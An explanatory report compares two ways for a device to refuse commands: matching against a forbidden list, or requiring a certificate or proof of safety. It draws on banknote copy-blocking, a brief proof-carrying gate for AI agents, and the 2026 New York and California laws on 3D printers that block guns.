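# Recognizing prohibited content versus requiring certified safe commands in devices

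## Two ways a device can refuse a command

Some machines turn digital files into physical things or movements. A 3D printer builds a part from a design, a benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's laboratory from a typed sequence of letters, and a robot arm follows a path that software has computed. Most of these machines carry out any valid instruction they receive. Lawmakers and manufacturers have begun to want machines that refuse some instructions, such as a printer that will not make a gun or a synthesizer that will not make part of a dangerous virus.

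A device can check each command against a list of prohibited things and refuse only those that match, or it can run only commands that come with evidence that they are safe or that someone has approved them. Antivirus software works in the first way, and a phone that installs programs only from an official store works in the second. Both designs need a *gate*, a part of the device that every command must pass through before the device acts on it.

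### From a design file to a moving motor

*Formalizing Linear Motion G-Code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (He, Nandi and Pai, 2025) follows a small mechanical part through the whole chain of 3D-printing software. A designer draws the part in a computer-aided design (CAD) program, which exports the part's surface as a mesh of triangles. A program called a slicer then cuts the mesh into horizontal layers, here 0.2 millimetres thick, and writes the printer's path in G-code, a machine-tool language from the 1960s. For example, the command `G1 F2400 X160.02 Y156.838 E0.147` moves the nozzle in a straight line to the given X and Y coordinates at 2,400 millimetres a minute, while feeding 0.147 millimetres of plastic filament. G-code of this kind has no loops or conditions, so even a modest object requires a very long list of such moves.

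The printer's firmware, the software inside the machine, turns each requested move into motor signals. In Smoothieware, an open-source firmware, one module divides the move into line segments, another calculates speeds and accelerations and queues the segments, and a third sends step and direction signals to the motors.

A gate could sit at several points along this chain, and its position determines what information it can use. *SAMS* (2026), a proposal for securing 3D printing, analyzes the mesh, after the CAD program and before the slicer. CAD programs and slicers vary widely, but nearly all CAD programs can export a mesh, and people sell and share meshes online.

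However, the printer runs G-code that a slicer generates from the mesh. He and colleagues show a part with a valid design whose slightly curved gap printed as a rectangle because the walls around it were too thin. They therefore analysed the G-code, which captures the combined effect of the design, the slicer and the slicer's settings. They were looking for failed prints, but a gate that looks for forbidden ones could analyse G-code for the same reason. It would also face the same difficulties, because two slicers can produce quite different G-code for the same part, and the numbers are hard to trace back to a shape. The gate would therefore have to rebuild the object before judging it. At the level of motor signals, a gate would have only one short segment at a time, which is enough to enforce a speed limit but far too little to identify what the printer is making.

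The law has so far left open where the check should take place. New York's statute, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, covers mesh files, other CAD files and "geometric code". According to the trade site 3D Printing Industry, an earlier version of California's bill listed several designs, including a printer that accepts code from only one slicer. That restriction matters because users could bypass a check inside a slicer if the printer also accepted jobs from elsewhere.

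DNA synthesis involves fewer steps because the order is already the sequence. The check can run at the company that receives the order or inside the benchtop machine.

### Recognizers, certificates and their errors

A *recognizer* is a gate's test that compares a command with known forbidden things and refuses any match. Someone has to collect those things first, and New York's statute authorizes a state agency to keep a library of gun files, including scans of seized firearms, for developers of such tests.

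A *certificate* is evidence attached to a command for the gate to check, such as a proof or a signed approval. The *checker* is the small program or circuit that verifies the certificate. A proof shows that the command meets a *safety rule*, a precise written condition that computer scientists also call a formal specification. An engineer can write "the nozzle never leaves the print bed" as a safety rule, but nobody has a comparably precise version of "this object is harmless".

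The checker can be small because the hard work of finding a proof happens elsewhere. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate for AI agents, programs that book, pay and send documents on someone's behalf. Before the gate runs a request, the agent must supply a proof that the request keeps to an agreed contract. Finding the proof may take a long search, but checking it is easy, just as checking a solved puzzle is easier than solving it. If the proof fails, the gate blocks the request and returns the reason to the agent, which can try again.

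Gates of both designs make two kinds of error. A *miss*, or false negative, is a forbidden command that the gate lets through, and a *false alarm*, or false positive, is a legitimate command that it refuses.

### What the gate looks for, and what it does when it finds nothing

Choosing between the two designs involves two separate decisions, though people often describe it as one. The first is which evidence the gate looks for, signs that a command is forbidden or signs that it is acceptable. The second is the default, which is what the gate does with a command when it finds no evidence.

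Computer security has separated these for some time. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, written for the US standards institute NIST, distinguish a list of programs known to be good, a list of programs known to be malicious, and a remainder that nobody has yet judged. The software they describe can enforce these lists in several modes, and the modes differ in how they treat the remainder. One blocks it, one asks the user or an administrator, and one runs it. (The guide's "whitelist" and "blacklist" have since become "allowlist" and "denylist" in much official writing, and CodePath, in a guide to such terms, gives the official US phrase for the strict policy as "deny-all, permit-by-exception".)

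Suppose a printer receives three jobs: a gun part whose file is on the forbidden list, a shelf bracket that has a certificate, and a hinge designed this morning.

| Job | Recognizer that runs whatever does not match | Gate that requires a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Known bad: the listed gun part | Refuses it, because it matches | Refuses it, because it has no valid certificate |
| Known good: the certified bracket | Runs it, because nothing matches | Runs it, because the certificate checks out |
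| Never seen before: the new hinge, with no certificate | Runs it | Refuses it |

The two gates give the same result for the first two jobs but not for the hinge, which neither has any evidence about. The certificate gate refuses it, which is a false alarm because the part really is a hinge. The recognizer allows it, but would also have allowed an uncatalogued gun part, which would have been a miss. Improving the list of known things can't remove this difference, because the recognizer allows unknown jobs by default and the certificate gate refuses them.

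A certificate gate stops a new design because it lacks a certificate, not because it is new. If an office issues certificates after reviewing designs, a new hinge must wait for that review. If the certificate is a proof, the designer can submit it with the file, and the gate can accept an object that no reviewer has seen, provided someone has managed to write a suitable safety rule.

Some real rules mix the two. *Blocking technology* is the term in New York and California law for a gate that keeps a 3D printer from making guns or certain gun parts. Under New York's definition the printer must not start a job unless the file "has been evaluated by a firearms blueprint detection algorithm" and found not to be a gun file. California's definition, in the text of the law signed in September 2026 that appears in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), is nearly identical. Read quickly, this looks like refusal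 by default, and for a file that the algorithm never examined it is. But the algorithm's task in the New York text is to flag files that could produce a gun. A new file that it examines and does not flag will print. In terms of the table, both states have described a recognizer that nobody may skip, and the hinge runs. (Neither state has yet set the performance standards such a gate must meet.)

The importance of the third row depends on how many jobs fall into it. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend allowing only known-good programs on computers in high-risk settings, and find this more practical on centrally managed machines that do the same work every day. They judge it generally infeasible for home and small-office computers because nobody manages those centrally. The same split seems likely among physical devices. A factory printer that makes the same forty parts all year rarely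 gets a new job, while a hobbyist's printer may get one every evening. Sedgewick and colleagues also recommend a trial period in which the software logs unlisted programs but lets them run. A standard-setter could do the same with printers or synthesizers and count the never-seen jobs before choosing a default.

### The older case for refusing by default

The classic argument for the strict default comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on shared computers, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They gave two reasons. First, the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of its objects, so a lack of permission is the safer starting point. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends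 to cause a wrongful refusal, which the person refused soon notices. A mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to let something through, and in normal use nobody may notice.

This second reason applies well to devices. A device's owner will complain if a certificate gate wrongly refuses a bracket, but the only person who knows that a recognizer wrongly passed a gun part has no wish to report it. The two designs therefore differ in how visible their errors are as well as in how many they make, and a low count of reported misses is weak evidence that a recognizer works.

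Two more of the principles apply to any gate, whatever its default. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder include start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They are also wary of saving time by reusing an earlier check's result, since the authority behind it may have changed. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protective part small enough for people to inspect line by line, because ordinary use will not expose its flaws. A proof checker meets this requirement better than a recognizer that relies on a large and growing library.

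They wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as laws, and that a design that breaks one deserves a careful review. Another principle on the same list counts somewhat against requiring certified commands. It says protection should be easy enough that people use it routinely and correctly, and a printer that rejects most of its owner's designs will struggle to meet that standard.

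Refusing a command is not always harmless. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the safe default with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. The door's safe state depends on which side a person is on. A printer that refuses a job sits idle, but a robot arm that refuses its next command while holding a heavy load over someone's hands may make the situation more dangerous. The robot arm's standard therefore has to define how to stop safely as well as when to refuse.

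### What a certificate establishes

A requirement that a device run "only certified commands" is still incomplete, because a certificate can establish three quite different facts.

A certificate can show that the command meets a written rule. George Necula introduced this idea for software in 1997, with programs that carry their own safety proofs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extended it to physical machines in *Provably safe systems* (2023), where a "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks actions against a formal specification. Their examples include drones, robots and chemical synthesis. Such a certificate is valid no matter who sent the command. But it is only as good as the rule, and Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement cannot fix an agreement whose terms are wrong.

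A certificate can establish that an authority approved the command. A person or an office reviews the command and signs it, and the device checks the signature. This can cover judgements that nobody knows how to write as a rule, but it depends on the reviewer's care.

A certificate may instead show only that a particular source produced the command. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) explains that a digital signature on software identifies who controlled the code when it was signed and shows that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the code is harmless, and the paper's list of threats includes somebody signing malicious code. The printer that obeys a single slicer relies on this sort of certificate, so its safety depends on whatever the slicer checked beforehand.

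Approval and source are easy to confuse because a digital signature can show either. They differ in what the signer did before signing. Sedgewick and colleagues mention keeping them separate by having the software's maker sign each program to show that it is authentic, and the organization that uses it sign to show that it is approved. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula considered evidence of origin weak because trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. His objection also applies to approvals, though less strongly when the approver has examined the job.

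### The decisions in order

Someone who writes a standard for such a device has to settle the following, and the earlier answers limit the later ones.

1. Can a machine recognize the harm at all? The issuer of a banknote can print a mark on it for machines to find. A gun part offers only its shape, and a dangerous gene only its sequence.
2. How many misses and false alarms are tolerable, and who measures them, given that some users will try to get around the gate?
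3. How much of the criteria should be public? Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the mechanism open and only the keys secret. A forbidden list fits that advice badly, since the list may itself be a collection of dangerous designs, and New York's statute bars those who receive its library from publishing it.
4. Can anyone write the harm, or enough of it, as a safety rule? A proof also assumes a *world model*, a description of the machine and its surroundings that the proof takes to be true, and somebody has to vouch for that.
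5. Where no rule will do, who approves jobs, and how do they withdraw an approval?
6. Do people write the commands, or does AI? The guarantee that Ciliberto and colleagues prove for their gate holds for a hostile agent as well as a careful one, as long as the gate isolates the agent and the descriptions of its tools are accurate.

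## Banknotes: recognizing a mark placed by the issuer

Image software and colour copiers have refused to reproduce banknotes for more than twenty years. They use a recognizer built into ordinary products, which makes them an obvious precedent for making 3D printers or DNA synthesizers refuse prohibited jobs. Recognizing banknotes is unusually easy, though, mostly for reasons specific to banknotes.

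### How the system got into ordinary products

During the 1990s, scanners and colour printers became cheap enough for people to counterfeit money at home. Digital equipment produced less than 1 percent of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 and about 52 percent in 2005, according to *Counterfeit Deterrence*, a US government fact sheet. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), a study of threats to US banknotes, describes the typical "hobbyist" counterfeiter as a young adult, perhaps 18, who works alone and prints a few notes at a time. Such people are much harder for police to trace than a gang with a printing press.

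On 8 May 2000, the governors of the G10 central banks authorized a group of central banks to develop a system to combat counterfeiting done on personal computers. The Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000) calls the group SSG 2 and reports that it had already begun asking manufacturers and software developers for help. The governors publicly urged the industry to cooperate.

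The group later became the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group. In March 2004 the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* announced that the group had developed a Counterfeit Deterrence System, which several leading hardware and software makers had adopted voluntarily. The group then had 27 members, all central banks or note-printing authorities. Its *About CBCDG* now lists 36 members.

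Customers already had the system when it was announced. It first appeared in Adobe's image editor Photoshop in October 2003, an Adobe spokesman told Route Fifty (*Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*, 2004). He said other imaging programs and many digital colour copiers used it too. The central banks gave companies the code for free and asked Adobe not to publicize it. A spokeswoman for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would not say how many companies had adopted it, citing confidentiality agreements.

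In August 2004, the European Central Bank's *Euro banknotes* (2004) said the bank wanted a European law requiring makers and importers of computer hardware and software to include the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's modules, and mentioned a public consultation on the idea. The group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which dates from a time when it had 32 members, still describes adoption as voluntary, but says some countries were considering legislation, procurement preferences or import restrictions. The system remains in use, and the European Central Bank (2025) listed it among the group's current responses to digital counterfeiting in an opinion on an EU anti-counterfeiting programme.

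Manufacturers had little reason to refuse, because the component cost them nothing and the group worked with them to ensure that customers would notice no loss of performance. A gate that slows a machine or rejects a large share of its owner's jobs would probably need a legal mandate like the ones New York and California have chosen for 3D printers.

### What the system does

The central banks describe the system only in outline. On a computer or imaging device that includes it, users cannot scan or copy the image of a protected banknote. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* is slightly more specific, stating that customers cannot open detailed images of banknotes in Photoshop.

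Photoshop's gate therefore acts when a file enters the program, before any editing or printing. A copier's gate has to act inside the machine that makes the copy. Several gates may check the same forbidden job between the original paper and the printed copy, so no single company has to catch everything.

An image that the system does not recognize opens normally, like the unlisted hinge in the earlier example.

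### Why banknotes suit a recognizer

Banknote designs are few and change slowly. The euro has had seven denominations and two series of designs since 2002, and the European Central Bank phased in the second series from 2013. The US government planned in 2006 to introduce new designs every seven to ten years. Even with three dozen issuers, ordinary product updates can keep a device's list of designs current.

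The people who keep this list also know about each new entry before anyone else. A central bank finishes a design long before the public sees the note, so the detector can be ready on the day of issue. With most forbidden lists, someone has to discover a malicious program or seize an unfamiliar gun before a recognizer can be updated to detect it.

The issuer also designs the note, so it can print a mark on it for machines to find. Central banks already did this for other purposes. The European Central Bank's *The security features of the euro banknotes*, written before the notes existed, described planned machine-readable features that would let central banks and makers of vending machines check that a note was genuine. With a mark, the detector only has to search for one known signal, rather than judge whether a picture resembles money.

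If a security feature stops working, the issuer can replace it. The European Central Bank's 2004 article describes this as routine. A new feature works well at first, counterfeiters' technology eventually catches up, and researchers have to develop another. A defender who did not design the forbidden object, such as a virus, cannot change it to make it easier to recognize.

Banknotes are also well suited to recognition by appearance because a counterfeit does its harm by looking like a banknote. A test of appearance therefore checks the property that makes it harmful. When an object does harm through its function, its appearance is only a clue to whether it is harmful.

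Finally, few lawful print jobs look like money. Invoices, posters and family photographs do not closely resemble a twenty-euro note, so a check that refuses every detailed picture of a banknote will rarely affect most users.

### The cost to lawful users

Some people have good reasons to reproduce banknotes, for example in advertisements or textbooks. When news of the Photoshop feature spread in 2004, some artists and graphic designers complained that it would interfere with lawful work.

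Their complaint points to a kind of false alarm that better detection cannot prevent. Adobe notes that some countries allow reproduction for specific purposes and under certain restrictions, while others treat any reproduction as a crime. The European Central Bank (2013) has its own decision on reproducing euro notes. A detector can establish that an image shows a banknote, but not which country's law applies or what the user plans to do with the picture. It can therefore recognize a banknote correctly and still refuse a designer's legitimate command.

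In countries where the technology restricts copying, the central bank or another authority supplies images that people may reproduce under its rules, and the group's website explains where to get them. The recognizer thus relies on a separate authority to handle lawful exceptions. This works tolerably when exceptions are rare and a substitute image is nearly as good as the user's own, but it helps less when a designer needs one particular photograph. The group's public answers include no figures on how often the block affects lawful users.

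Software that inspects images could also reveal information about them to others. The 2004 announcement said that the technology cannot track how anyone uses a computer or imaging tool. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *CDS* repeats this and adds that independent testing found no effect on individual privacy. Readers have to take these assurances largely on trust, since the group names no tester and gives no results.

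It also doesn't address a separate complaint, that Adobe told customers too little about the feature. The central banks had asked Adobe to keep quiet about it, and the company made plans to tell customers more only after the press had reported it. A new standard could easily avoid this by requiring manufacturers to tell buyers that the gate exists, whether or not the standard makes the detection method public.

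### Counterfeiting is rare, but the system's share of the credit is unknown

Very little of the money people now handle is counterfeit. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that authorities withdrew about 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, 20 percent fewer than in 2024. That was 14 for every million genuine notes, one of the lowest rates since the currency began. Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundesbank* (2026) reports that the German central bank also recorded less counterfeit money in Germany in the first half of 2026.

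Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, estimated that U.S. domestic circulation most likely contains about one counterfeit for every 80,000 genuine notes, with an upper limit of about one in 40,000. The European rate looks similar, but it is based on counterfeits found over a year, whereas Judson estimated how many were circulating at any one moment.

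The US Treasury published an estimate in 2006 that one note in 10,000 was counterfeit, so the American rate appears to have dropped sharply during the system's lifetime. But such comparisons depend heavily on the starting figure. In the same year, the National Research Council gave a rate of only five counterfeits per million notes, a twentieth of the Treasury's.

The Federal Reserve's sorting machines provide a more consistent series. They detected 56.7 suspected counterfeits per million $100 notes in fiscal year 1996, 21.1 in 2004 and 7.6 in 2023. Almost three quarters of the fall had occurred by the end of fiscal 2004, about a year after the system appeared in Photoshop. Judson links the decline to the introduction of more secure notes, and the National Research Council found that counterfeit $100 notes came mainly from professional criminals. The series is therefore weak evidence of the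 effect of a system meant to stop people with home computers.

Judson wrote that nobody can be certain how much each factor contributed to the decline, but suggested that better banknotes and public education were partly responsible. The National Research Council credited good design and strong enforcement. Neither Judson's paper nor the European Central Bank's announcement of its 2025 figures mentions the Counterfeit Deterrence System. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many counterfeits the system has prevented.

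Measuring whether the system works is difficult in practice. A researcher would want to compare equipment that has the system with equipment that lacks it, but the identities of the companies involved are partly secret. Counts of blocked attempts would be the most direct evidence, but the system does not track use, in order to protect privacy.

Digital counterfeiting continues. Judson found that nearly 90 percent of the counterfeits in denominations of $20 and below were of low quality, the kind typically made with inkjet printers or copiers. Outside researchers have also reported weaknesses in the detector. These findings show that the system does not reliably stop home counterfeiting, but they do not prove that it has failed, because there might have been far more low-quality counterfeits without it.

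A check in office equipment also could never have stopped all counterfeiting, because it does not affect notes made on printing presses. People passed roughly $56 million in counterfeits inside the United States in fiscal 2005. About $31 million of that came from inkjet printing and photocopier-type processes, and the remaining $25 million came from printing presses, most of them foreign.

### Other defences catch what the system misses

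The central banks call the system one of several layers of protection. A counterfeiter who prints a note still has to persuade someone to take it, and banks and sorting machines examine it later. Judson cites Secret Service investigations indicating that a counterfeit rarely passes through more than a couple of transactions before it is detected.

These later checks are far from perfect. The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeit banknotes in circulation* reports that some of the counterfeits withdrawn in Germany in 2025 were printed with "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy", and presumably somebody had accepted them. Even so, authorities have long expected to rely on the note as well as on the equipment. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) predicted that casual counterfeiters would eventually be able to copy the flat printed image, and recommended features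 that require special materials and manufacturing.

A single miss also does limited damage. The person left holding the counterfeit loses its face value, which can hurt, but passed counterfeits cost about 30 cents per US resident in fiscal 2023. Society can tolerate a recognizer of unknown accuracy when its failures do this little damage.

### When the precedent applies

Someone who cites banknotes in support of a recognizer for another device should check how many of these conditions the new case shares:

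- One accepted authority decides what belongs on the list. Where lawfulness depends on who is using the device or where, the gate will need other information besides the object.
- The list is short, and its keepers learn of new entries before users can make them. Otherwise the recognizer will always run some way behind.
- The defender designs the forbidden object, and can add a mark and later replace it. Gun parts fail this condition.
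- The harm depends on resemblance to the listed object. If a different-looking object can do the same harm, matching covers only part of the danger.
- Few lawful jobs resemble the forbidden ones, and the people who need those jobs have another way to get them done.
- Each miss does little damage, and someone else has a good chance of catching it afterwards. When one miss could cost lives, a standard needs measured evidence that the recognizer works, and the banknote system's public record does not supply an example of it.

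## Gun parts: recognizing a shape in a 3D printer

New York and California each passed a law in 2026 that could eventually ban the sale of 3D printers that don't block the printing of guns. Gun parts are harder to recognize than banknotes because they carry no machine-readable mark, new designs appear without notice, and many lawful objects look like them. Both legislatures allowed for the possibility that nobody can build an adequate blocking system, and neither law yet imposes any requirements on printers being sold.

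### New York: a sales ban unless experts find it infeasible

New York's governor signed the law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. Executive Law section 837-aa (New York State Senate, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers*, 2026) defines the law's terms and sets up a group of experts. General Business Law section 396-eeee (New York State Senate, *Three-dimensional printers*, 2026) bans the sale or delivery of printers without blocking technology.

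The law defines "printer" broadly, as any machine that can build an object from a digital design file or reshape an object by removing material. A computer numerical control (CNC) milling machine, which carves a shape out of a block of metal, wood or plastic, therefore counts as a 3D printer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to this while the bill was pending, because such machines often cost tens of thousands of dollars and serve commercial manufacturers. But some are much cheaper. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Firearms* (2026), a staff analysis of that state's bill, mentions a $3,250 milling machine that its maker sells already programmed to complete several assault-style weapons. A law limited to machines that add material would not cover it. Because this law does cover milling machines, the recognizer has to read cutting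 instructions as well as printing ones.

The forbidden objects are firearms and "illegal firearm parts". These parts include unfinished frames or receivers, major components of a firearm, and anything designed and intended to convert a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The frame or receiver is the body that holds a gun's working parts, and federal law requires licensed manufacturers to put a serial number on it. A gun without a serial number is commonly called a ghost gun.

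Several steps must precede the ban. The state must convene the working group within ninety days after the law takes effect, and the group then has up to a year to recommend minimum standards. The state's criminal justice division has nine months after that to issue rules, and the ban begins a year after the rules. On 10 June, ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026) reported that the law would take effect the following week. If each step takes as long as the statute permits, the ban will start around the middle of 2029.

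By the same calculation, the deadline for convening the group passed in mid-September 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the state has named the group's members or that the group has met.

The group can also halt the process. If it determines and reports that requiring blocking technology is not technologically feasible, the state need not issue any rules until the group decides otherwise, and the sales ban cannot take effect without rules. The statute does not define "technologically feasible", and the same group recommends the performance standards that blocking technology must meet. Whether it finds the technology feasible, and so whether the ban can take effect, will therefore depend on how strict it thinks those standards should be.

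The EFF worried that companies hoping to profit from the mandate could fill the group, since the bill did not require peer review, and that independent experts could at most delay the mandate. The enacted text partly addresses these concerns by requiring experts in fields that include digital security and consumer product safety, and by leaving the rules to the state. However, it does not require the group to publish tests that support its conclusion on feasibility, which another state could easily require.

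### California: no duty without an outside standard

California's AB 2047, which the governor signed on 26 September 2026, makes its sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private organization that publishes consensus technical standards. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the California Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting no later than 1 July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for equipping printers with firearm blocking technology and whether that standard demonstrates that this is technologically feasible. If the department finds that both conditions hold, it has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations containing minimum performance standards. The sales ban begins one year after that.

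In June, the Public Safety Committee's staff had information that ASTM would publish a few months before September 2028. If it does and the department uses its full 24 months, the ban would begin around mid-2031. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to look. The act does not forbid it to keep looking, but nothing else in the act would start the ban.

New York's rule goes ahead unless the state's experts report that blocking is infeasible, whereas California's ban can lapse if an outside organization publishes nothing.

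In California, the department will also have to judge whether the ASTM standard "demonstrates" feasibility, although a technical standard normally describes what a product must do and how to test it, not whether any product can pass. Committee staff doubted in June that the department had the technical capacity to write such standards itself, or even to tell whether ASTM's would satisfy the bill as it then stood. The final act lets the department depart from ASTM's definitions and requirements and adopt standards from another state's government, so New York's rules could become a model for California's if they come first.

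Many descriptions of AB 2047 are out of date because the bill changed so much. Under an early version, the state would have certified detection algorithms. The June draft would have required manufacturers to attest to their own compliance by fixed dates and made it a crime to disable the gate in order to make guns. *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, from the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, describes how amendments in August replaced the deadlines with the wait for ASTM. The enacted text doesn't include the crime of disabling the gate or the June draft's exemption for printers sold only to industries such as aerospace and medical engineering.

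The two laws differ in several other ways that affect who has to comply.

| | New York | California, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Those that add material and those that remove it | 3D printers; other California gun laws name milling machines separately |
| Forbidden objects | Firearms, unfinished frames or receivers, major components, machine-gun conversion parts | Firearms, as the Penal Code defines them, and machine-gun conversion devices |
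| Exemptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, once the attorney general has verified them | Printers used only to make entertainment props, and any others the department adds |
| Enforcement | Injunctions and restitution; $5,000 per product for gun industry members; lawsuits by anyone harmed | Makes the sale unlawful but names no penalty |

Both laws regulate sales, so people can keep using printers they already own. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, also describes existing machines as exempt in California. Resale there is less clear, because the June draft would have exempted private sales of older printers but the final act does not mention them. The act's only exemption depends on what the buyer will later do with the printer, which is awkward for shops.

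### What the shared definition demands

Both laws let a print job start once an algorithm has "determined" that the file is not a gun file. In practice, this means that a recognizer found no match. Showing that a part could not serve in a gun would require a description of every part that could. The lack of a match is evidence that a part could not serve in a gun only as far as the library and the comparison method cover the guns people actually make.

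A file that passes on Monday may fail on Friday because the library has grown, even though the object has not changed. A proof that an object meets a fixed safety rule would not expire in this way. A standard therefore has to specify whether a printer may rely on an earlier pass when the owner prints the same file again.

A compliant printer may also stop working altogether. It must refuse any file that the algorithm has not examined, so if the algorithm runs on a company's server and the connection fails, the printer will print nothing, including harmless objects such as shelf brackets. New York's definition describes the algorithm as a "software service", which allows it to run on a server but does not require it to.

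The definitions also require technology "capable of ensuring" that the printer behaves this way. An engineer can come close to ensuring that every job goes through the algorithm, and an inspector can test for that, but nobody can ensure that the algorithm is always right. California's June draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2026) describes in detail, had separate standards for the two parts. It called the part that forces jobs through the check a "software controls process" and the recognizer a "firearm blueprint detection algorithm". It also required acceptable rates of both false alarms and misses, and barred any demand for zero misses.

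The final act dropped all of this. It still refers to a detection algorithm but no longer defines one, so the department will probably have to define it. The department could conceivably read "determined not to be" strictly and require evidence that a part is harmless, in which case a new hinge would not print without a certificate. The June definition, under which the algorithm flags files that can produce a gun, makes that reading unlikely. Even so, the regulations should state which reading applies, because the choice affects every new design.

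### Why a shape is harder than a mark

The proposed technology would compare every design with a digital library of firearm parts and reject any that are similar, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Programs of this kind generally reduce each model to a set of measurements, such as its proportions and the arrangement of its surfaces. They then compare those measurements with the ones stored for each known part and report a match when the similarity passes a threshold.

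Someone has to choose how closely a part must match a design in the library before the program reports it. A strict threshold will rarely stop a harmless part, but it will catch little beyond the designs already in the library. A looser one will catch more gun parts, but also more brackets, handles and toys. The choice is much easier for banknotes, because they carry a printed mark that software can look for.

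The same news report, as PBS carried it, compares the idea to a phone app that identifies trees or flowers from a photograph. The comparison conveys the general method, but the printer's task is harder. Someone using a plant app normally points the phone at a plant, so the app only has to choose the nearest species. A printer's gate has to recognize that nearly everything it checks is not a gun. A wrong answer from the plant app also does very little harm.

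Some of the forbidden parts are not defined by shape alone. New York's conversion parts are those "designed and intended" for a certain use. California's Penal Code defines a firearm as a device designed to be used as a weapon. California's June draft went further by including "firearm precursor parts", which cover an unfinished item that someone markets or sells to the public to become a frame. Under that definition, two identical pieces of plastic can have different legal status because of how someone advertised one of them. The design file doesn't record intention, so even a perfect measurement of the shape would not settle whether the part is forbidden.

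The word "unfinished" causes a separate problem. California's definition covers an item once someone could readily complete it as a working frame. Deciding what counts as "readily" takes judgement, and software needs a more exact boundary than that. In 2022 the federal firearms agency similarly extended its own definition to partially complete frames that people can readily turn into working ones, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in 2025 after a legal challenge.

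Ordinary objects also share much of a gun's geometry, since tools, toys and household repairs use tubes, pins, levers and hand grips. A coalition of technology and civil-rights groups told the California Senate Committee on Public Safety that the algorithms might mistake simple shapes, film props and toys for gun parts. California's exemption for prop-makers addresses part of this problem, but it covers only printers used exclusively for entertainment props, not a family printer that a parent uses to make a toy blaster. A prop gun that looks real may be unable to fire, so resemblance alone doesn't make it harmful, as it does a fake banknote.

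### Where the check runs

California's June draft listed three ways to build the check into a printer, but the final act leaves them out. New York's definition allows hardware, software, firmware or other integrated measures. ASTM and the two states therefore still have to choose how to build in the check. The choice greatly affects open-source printers, whose designs and software anyone may read, change and share.

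In the firmware design, the algorithm runs on the printer and examines all incoming G-code, so owners can use any slicer. But the printer's fairly modest processor must rebuild the object from the code. The coalition argued that printers cannot do this on their own and that manufacturers would have to send every job to a remote server. Firmware checks also conflict with open-source firmware, which exists so that owners can modify it. To guarantee that the check stays in place, a manufacturer would have to prevent owners from installing firmware it had not approved, and the printer would no longer be open in the usual sense.

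The draft's "integrated pre-print software design" moves the check into the slicer, and the printer accepts code only from that program. The program can examine the original mesh, and it usually runs on a computer with more processing power than the printer. But the owner can no longer choose a slicer, and the manufacturer may require its own. A small manufacturer that now relies on a free slicer would have to adapt one and lock its printer to it. If the manufacturer closed, its customers would need another approved source of print jobs, and a standard could require manufacturers to plan for that.

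The draft mentioned "handshake authentication" only briefly, as an example of a design that might suit open-source systems, and did not define it. In computing, a handshake is an exchange of messages that two programs use to establish that they may work together. Here, the printer would presumably accept a job from any program that could prove it was an approved checker. Several slicers could qualify, including open-source ones. However, anyone can modify an open-source program, so somebody would have to decide which modified versions to approve and how quickly. The draft would have allowed this design only if it was at least as effective and as hard to defeat as the other two.

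A handshake would in effect attach a certificate to each print job, showing only that an approved program had checked the file. If the checker failed to recognize a new gun design, the job would still reach the printer with a valid certificate.

Of the three, the handshake seems the most promising way to keep open-source printers on the market, though it also has the most left to specify. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* warns that open-source designs would lack the required functions and might become unusable in the state. It also suggests that a third party could sell file checking to manufacturers that cannot build their own, possibly charging for each job. A shared service would help small manufacturers comply, but every hobbyist would then depend on a company that could raise its prices or shut down. A standard-setter who chose this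 route could require a checker that is free or maintained by a public body.

### Can anyone build it?

Everytown for Gun Safety, the gun-control group that sponsored AB 2047, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that "the technology already exists" to identify and block gun files. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, cites unnamed 3D-printing professionals who believe the technology does not exist and cannot be built.

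These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they involve two different tasks. The June draft required detectors to do both. At a minimum, they had to find gun files that people commonly share on internet forums, along with modified versions of them. More generally, they had to identify, with a high degree of accuracy, any file that could be used to make a firearm or an illegal part. The first task resembles what antivirus software does with known malicious programs, and a printer could plausibly do it usefully. The second requires the software to judge what an unfamiliar shape could do once printed and assembled.

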